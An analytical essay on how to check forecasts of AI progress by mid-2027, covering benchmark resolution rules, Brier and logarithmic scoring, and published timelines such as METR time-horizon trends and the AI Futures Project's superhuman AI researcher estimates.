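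> Will a model available to any paying customer in the United States by 30 June 2027 score at least 30% on GDPx? The answer depends on the overall score across all eleven fields, as shown on the benchmark's website at the end of 31 July 2027 (UTC). Models may use their own companies' tools, and tasks that a safety filter blocks count as failures. If the tasks have changed, the new score is shifted on the logit scale so that Claude Opus 5.5 still scores 12%. If the new version has no score for Opus 5.5, the answer is based on the last table for the old version.

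Several of these clauses could change the answer. Gemini 4 Carbon, in second place, was open only to selected cybersecurity teams, so a model with similarly restricted access in June wouldn't count. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind GDPx, says safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the three fields where the filters were active, Astra would rank first.

SemiAnalysis plans to update the benchmark every three to six months, so at least one update should arrive before the target date. Suppose that on a harder version Opus 5.5 scores 8% and a new model scores 24%. The new model's odds are then 3.6 times those of Opus 5.5. Applying that ratio to Opus 5.5's 12% on the original version gives the new model 33%, so the answer is yes, although no table shows a score above 24%. One shared model is weak support for this conversion, which only works if the two versions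 differ by a constant shift in log-odds.

GDPx has results from only one date, so a forecaster can't estimate its slope directly. The best score would reach 26% by the end of June if the odds doubled every 178 days, as on Humanity's Last Exam, or 86% if they doubled every 44 days, as on the hardest FrontierMath problems. A 60% probability of reaching the 30% threshold would be reasonable, but the forecaster should say that it is mostly judgment.

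### Scoring a yes/no forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. The US intelligence community's research agency used it as the official measure in a forecasting tournament it ran from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and changes of government. The table applies it to four possible answers to the METR question.

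| Forecast | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Someone who believes 38% and says so expects a score of 0.38 × 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.14, or about 0.24. Saying 80% instead would raise it to about 0.41.

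A forecaster needs two skills to get a good average score. The first is calibration, which means that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The second is giving much higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Someone who only says 60% or 40% can be perfectly calibrated but, as Tetlock says, not very interesting. The best forecasters in his tournament stood out most on the second skill.

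### Scoring two forecasts with the same median

Suppose two forecasters expect the index to be at 177 in mid-2027. Both use a normal distribution, but the first is more confident and uses a standard deviation of 2 points, while the second uses 5. If the only question is whether the index will exceed 177, both say 50% and receive the same Brier score whatever happens.

The logarithmic score separates them. It is the natural logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the actual result:

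score = −ln σ − ½ ln(2π) − (x − m)²/(2σ²)

Here x is the result, m the median and σ the standard deviation. A higher score is better. The first term raises the score for a narrow distribution, and the last term lowers it when the result is far from the median, by more if the distribution was narrow.

| Actual index | Narrow forecast (σ = 2) | Wide forecast (σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 177 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
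| 178 | −1.7 | −2.5 |
| 181 | −3.6 | −2.8 |
| 185 | −9.6 | −3.8 |
| 189 | −19.6 | −5.4 |

The narrow forecast gets a higher log score (natural log) than the wide one if the result is within about 3 points of 177, but by at most 0.9. At 185, it scores 5.8 lower, because the wide forecast assigned that result about 330 times as much probability. At 189, it scores 14 lower.

Tetlock compares the harshest proper scoring rules to capital punishment, because a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong never recovers. The logarithmic score is one of these rules, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Under the Brier score, the penalty for the same mistake is 1, which a long series of good forecasts can offset. The logarithmic score suits questions where ruling out an outcome that then happens would be disastrous for anyone relying on the forecast.

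### One result says little about a trend

If the METR question resolves yes, a forecast of 38% was not wrong, because events with that probability happen more than a third of the time. A rival who forecast 60% gains some credibility, but gave a yes only 1.6 times the probability. It takes about 140 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose predictions come true 60% of the time, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

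A numerical result is more informative than a yes or no, but still rarely decisive. Suppose one forecaster expects the index to keep its slope and reach 176.9, another expects it to return to its older, slower pace and reach 172.3, and both forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 points. A result of 176 would be about five times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, while a result of 174.6 would be equally likely under both.

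Tetlock recommends asking clusters of related questions that each give a little evidence about a larger one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, for example, he would ask about naval clashes, fishing rights, drone sales and defense spending. A cluster on whether the straight lines continue could include the index at the end of March and the end of June, METR's horizons at 50% and 80% success, the GDPx score and the success rates OpenAI publishes for its own agents. The pattern of results matters as well as the number of correct forecasts. If METR's horizons rise on schedule while GDPx hardly moves, METR's tasks have probably become easier to train for than professional work in general.

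The results of these questions are correlated. A single strong model released in June could push all of them over their thresholds, and two questions about METR's time horizons share tasks and errors. Ten questions whose results have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A cluster of questions should therefore cover different organizations, kinds of tasks and dates.

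Tetlock also suggests letting opponents write the questions. Each side would contribute ten or twenty that it expects to answer better than the other, and say in advance how much a bad result would change its mind. A side that did better on both sets would clearly win. People who expect a plateau and people who expect an upward bend could do this now for mid-2027, though over seven months most of their forecasts would be so similar that they would have to look hard for questions on which they disagree.

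### What precision costs

The forecasting platform Metaculus calls "When will the United States collapse?" a poor, ambiguous question and offers a clearer one about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. A clairvoyant could easily answer the second question. But a country can lose many points without collapsing, so someone worried about collapse would learn little from the answer. Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance, in which the questions that are easiest to settle tend to be about small things.

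The METR question has the same weakness. It could resolve yes even if few companies trust a model with a week's work, which is the core of Naam's objection to METR's chart. METR has tried models on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

The headline of a forecast question can at least be worded so that readers don't overestimate what a yes would show. A Metaculus checklist for question approval includes checking whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria, the written rules that decide the outcome. "Will METR report an 80% time horizon of 40 hours?" would pass this check, with the remaining details left to the criteria, but "Will AI do week-long tasks by mid-2027?" would fail.

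More detailed resolution criteria can also cause problems. In the discussion of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one participant writes that it is not uncommon for Metaculus questions to resolve against the plain answer because of what most people would call a technicality. Requiring that much detail for every question would also discourage many people from writing questions.

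A forecaster who cares about how well AI does actual work can add a more direct question, for example whether OpenAI will report that its agents complete, without help, at least 70% of research tasks of four to eight hours. If the pace since March 2026 continued, the share would be close to 70% by the end of June. This question is more relevant to work than METR's, but it is harder to settle fairly because OpenAI controls both the tasks and the scoring.

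## Which published forecasts for 2027 can be checked?

Only a few of the 2027 forecasts still unresolved in December 2026 predict a number that someone will publish. Most predict that AI will have some ability, such as finishing a month's work or replacing AI researchers, without specifying how to tell whether it does.

### Tasks that take weeks or a month

The extrapolation in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* is nearly checkable. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, AI systems will be able to do a month of software work (167 hours) by the end of 2027. This means work that needs little background knowledge, such as a new employee's first project. The post gives no probability for that date, but its author expects future models to stay closer to this trend than to the slower long-run trend.

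Suppose the work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra means a 50% horizon of 40 hours in September 2026. That horizon would reach 167 hours, or one work month, in April 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in November 2027 if it doubles every seven months. The 80% horizon, starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026 and doubling every 131 days, would reach 167 hours in April 2028. The forecast of month-long tasks would then be correct at 50% success but miss by four months at 80%.

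*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* interprets METR's trend as implying that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks sometime between 2027 and 2031. Failure to reach that level by mid-2027 would not be evidence against the forecast, because the range extends to 2031.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. If "weeks" means at least 80 working hours, the same two calculations give December 2026 at 50% success and December 2027 at 80%. The claim could therefore come true before 2027 or late in the year, depending on the success rate required.

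Julian Schrittwieser, whose forecast that models would manage an eight-hour working day came true early, also expects them to outperform experts frequently on many tasks by the end of 2027. Nobody can score this forecast without first putting numbers on "frequently" and "many", and a generous judge might already call it true.

### Scores that GPT-5.4 predicted

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict scientific progress. Its question set, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and includes a "Time Capsule" of questions whose answers nobody knew yet. In the study, GPT-5.4 predicted that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam in October 2027 would be 74% without tools and 82% with them.

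Both figures look low. If the odds of a correct answer on the exam's text-only questions keep doubling every 178 days, the best score will pass 74% in February 2027 and 82% in June, and reach 88% by mid-October. Checking the forecasts requires a named leaderboard and a rule for which questions and tools count, because a score on the text-only questions can differ from a score on the full exam.

The study's other results also suggest that GPT-5.4 expects progress too late. Its date predictions were a median of 6.5 months late. In a Time Capsule question, Wu and colleagues told several models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use benchmark, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. However, the main date questions cover only advances that had happened by March 2026, so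 a forecaster who allowed for later dates would tend to predict dates that were too late even if its forecasts were sensible.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

*Forecast AI 2027* announced a series of questions that Metaculus runs on the milestones in *AI 2027*. In June 2025, Metaculus opened two benchmark questions relevant to mid-2027, which may or may not be part of that series.

Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) is about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with a time budget of 8 to 32 hours. In August 2025 the median forecast was 31 March 2027, with a 50% chance of a date between September 2026 and October 2027. Only 13 people had forecast. They gave less than a 1% chance to a date after 2029, so they put almost no weight on titotal's warning that scores may level off at about 1.4. The AI Digest survey used a best score of 1.13 for the end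 of 2025, so checking the forecast now requires a newer result from a run of 8 to 32 hours.

For Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), 101 forecasters estimated the US lead in AI on 1 January 2027. In October 2025 they expected a lead of 2.4 months on RE-Bench and 2.9 months on FrontierMath. Metaculus plans to settle the question by 1 June 2027. The lead could mean the time since an American model first reached the best foreign score, which someone can look up on 1 January. It could also mean the time foreign developers will need to match the best American score, in which case the length of any lead over five months would still be unknown on 1 June.

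The best-known Metaculus question is about when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Two readings of the site's question list from summer 2026 give different medians, 3 September 2027 and August 2028, so anyone who cites the question should check the current value. The earlier reading gives a range of September 2026 to November 2029. It also gives a median of November 2030 for the first AI system that is "general" rather than "weakly general".

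Two Manifold markets close on 31 December 2026, and their results will set the starting point for mid-2027 forecasts. In one of them, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders in April gave 54% to a score between 170 and 180, with a median of about 174. Epoch AI's fitted line reaches only 170 by the end of 2026. If the index ends the year at the traders' median, growth of 14 points a year would take it to about 181 by 30 June 2027. The person who settles the market may adjust the scores if Epoch AI changes what they mean.

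The Manifold market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* had a median of about 3.9 months in March. Traders gave an 18% chance to a doubling time under three months and 5% to one over seven. A new task suite counts only if it is a clear successor with tasks of comparable difficulty at the same length. This rule could decide the result, because if METR's November suite stretches the scale as much as its January suite did, a doubling time of 4.3 months on the old tasks becomes 3.6 months on the new ones, which falls in a different answer band.

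A comment on *Best METR time horizons in 2026* reports an informal poll of ten to twelve METR staff. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the longest 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. They also gave about a 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a work week would exceed both thresholds.

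### The AI Futures Project's update of November 2026

As summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the *AI 2027* scenario has AI passing the human level around mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. The underlying forecasts were less definite. Using the time-horizon method, Lifland and Jurkovic both gave a median of 2027 for superhuman coders, but Lifland's 80% interval ran to 2039. His May 2025 update had a median of 2029.

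By August 2026, the group was forecasting an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives median arrival dates of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. Lifland gave a 10% chance of it arriving before about the end of June 2027, and the other two gave higher chances. All three assumed that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

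Their simplest model shows why the dates differ so much. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. An Anthropic staff survey had found an average uplift of 4, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. METR had measured an uplift of at most 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downward, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

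On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

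The update compares several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | the recent pace continues without speeding up |
| Research uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 | each further index point adds ever more uplift |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 | the share of automated tasks keeps rising as before |
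| Tom Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | better software alone can sustain an explosion in progress |
| Self-reported labor uplift | mid-2028 | staff estimates keep growing exponentially |
| Full model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) | AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold |

Research taste is the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The first row gives a July date without uncertainty about the model's parameters and a September date with it. The earlier date in the second row is based on the assumption that there was no meaningful automation a year ago. If so, the whole speedup happened within twelve months, so the trend is steeper and reaches the goal sooner.

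The full model simulates many futures with different parameters, and the filter keeps those that match the 1.7-fold speedup. Such futures were rare under the group's August settings. They are also unusual because, in the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the dates moved later, because the speedup had to grow more slowly than in most other simulations.

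The six methods are not all independent of one another. The filter, the research-taste line and the calculation per index point all use METR's findings about Anthropic, and two other methods use Anthropic's own data. If AI has contributed less to Anthropic's progress than METR thinks, several of these dates move later together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modeling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

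### A milestone that nobody can look up

Benchmark forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher because benchmark scores are published online. Observing a superhuman AI researcher directly would require knowing which of two research teams a company would choose, and no company is likely to face that choice. Most of the evidence is also private, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR had found most informative.

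Even a simpler milestone is already disputed. Anthropic set a threshold at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. METR's best estimate is close to that, and Cotra, in a comment that Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. But Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* rejects this decision, but concedes that METR's estimate is for a newer internal model than the one behind Mythos 5.2. People who know the numbers still disagree about which model to judge and how much uncertainty to accept.

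Experiments could replace some of this judgment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speedup of 1.8. Random assignment provides better evidence than asking employees how productive they feel. But this pilot compares two models on a single task where success is easy to measure. Testing for a superhuman AI researcher would require comparing AI working alone with human experts working without AI on many open-ended research problems.

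The forecast also has a condition about a slowdown, and unless the group defines "substantial", nobody can know in advance which failures would count against it. If the milestone hasn't arrived by January 2028, the forecasters could blame any pause or delayed training run during 2027. Amodei had already called for a slowdown two months before the update appeared.

### Slower forecasts and sceptical replies

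Naam objects that forecasts like these rest on measures that don't match work inside AI companies. He cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is 110 to 150 times Naam's adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents at 80% success. Part of the gap may come from differences in success rates and in who timed the tasks, but Naam's figure has the advantage of being based on real assignments.

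If he is right, a forecast of automated research in 2027 will be wrong because of the messy parts of the job. Hong (2026), of Epoch AI, found something similar in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on actual Epoch AI tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. That result makes AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks seem distant, though a model can be good at AI research without doing every office job well.

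Another objection is that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which Naam reports as a finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. Their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. If AI accounted for 40% of the extra progress instead of 80%, the speedup from AI would be about 1.4 instead of 1.7, and the filtered model would have to keep a different set of simulations. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's answer that more staff, new data or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

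Some slower forecasts also assume that AI research will be automated, but at a later date. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a median date of the end of 2028 for automating AI research. Other people who took METR's report seriously still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

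*METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown, with the doubling time returning to seven months in 2026 or 2027, and METR's data can test this. In the first half of 2027, the horizon would grow 1.8-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 3.1-fold with one of 3.6 months. The difference is 0.8 doublings, only slightly more than a single model's typical distance from the trend since 2023, so one new record won't show which doubling time is right. The post still gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, so it does not forecast stagnation.

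### The open forecasts in one table

The platform probabilities are as of the dates given above and may have changed since. "Partly" means someone publishes relevant data, but a judge would have to fill in missing rules.

| Claim | Date | Quantity | Probability | Measurable today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*: a month of software work | end of 2027 | time horizon of 167 hours | none given | yes, if METR has enough long tasks |
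| Anthropic: tasks that take weeks | 2027 | time horizon | "could" | partly |
| Schrittwieser: models often beat experts | end of 2027 | none named | none given | no |
| GPT-5.4: Humanity's Last Exam | October 2027 | 74% without tools, 82% with | none given | yes, with a named leaderboard |
| Metaculus: RE-Bench | 31 March 2027 | score of 1.5 | 50% by then | yes, if someone runs it |
| Metaculus: US lead | 1 January 2027 | 2.4 to 2.9 months | none given | partly |
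| Metaculus: weakly general AI | September 2027 or August 2028 | announced system | 50% by then | partly |
| Manifold: capabilities index | end of 2026 | 170 to 180 | 54% | yes |
| Manifold: METR doubling time | end of 2026 | under 3 months | 18% | yes, if the new suite counts |
| Lifland and colleagues, August: Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 | a company's preference | 50% by each author's date | no |
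| Lifland and colleagues, November: superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | a company's preference | above 50% | no |
| Lifland and colleagues, November: AI better than top experts | before 2028 | virtually all tasks | 35–65% | no |
| *METR Time Horizons*: slower growth | 2026 or 2027 | doubling time near 7 months | "likely" | yes, after several models |
| OpenAI: AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI's own judgment | none given | no |

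### What observations by 30 June 2027 could show

GPT-5.4's forecast is the clearest to check. If a model scores above 74% on the full Humanity's Last Exam without tools by the end of June, the prediction for October is too low. If the best score is still around 65% by then, the prediction may be about right, and the straight line on the logit scale would be too steep.

The extrapolation to a month of software work could come true six months early if METR publishes a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of June. If the best model's horizon is below about 59 hours at that point, the forecast would look unlikely to be met, because doubling every four months would not raise the horizon to 167 hours by December. A horizon between those values would leave the question open.

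Of the fast forecasts, the filtered AI Futures model is the most exposed to contrary evidence, because it gives more than 50% to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of June. A clear miss would be easier to recognize than a success. If leading companies still depend on people to choose experiments and correct their AI systems, the milestone hasn't arrived. Lifland's August forecast gave a miss at least a 90% chance, because it put only 10% on the easier milestone of automated coding by the same date. A miss would therefore be at least 1.8 times as likely under that forecast as under the filtered model. It would count less against the group's overall view, which allows until the end of 2027.

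A second METR assessment would be more informative than further argument about definitions. The November update uses an AI speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the speedup keeps growing linearly, it reaches about 2.3 by mid-2027. If the part above 1 grows exponentially instead, the speedup reaches about 4.5. A new estimate still near 1.7 would count against both projections, though METR's uncertainty may be too large to distinguish 1.7 from 2.3.

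Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks can be checked against OpenAI's next figures. If the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents doubled every 131 days from his figure of 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach about an hour by the end of June 2027. A horizon of only 20 minutes by then would support his claim, provided that OpenAI's researchers still give the agents similar tasks.
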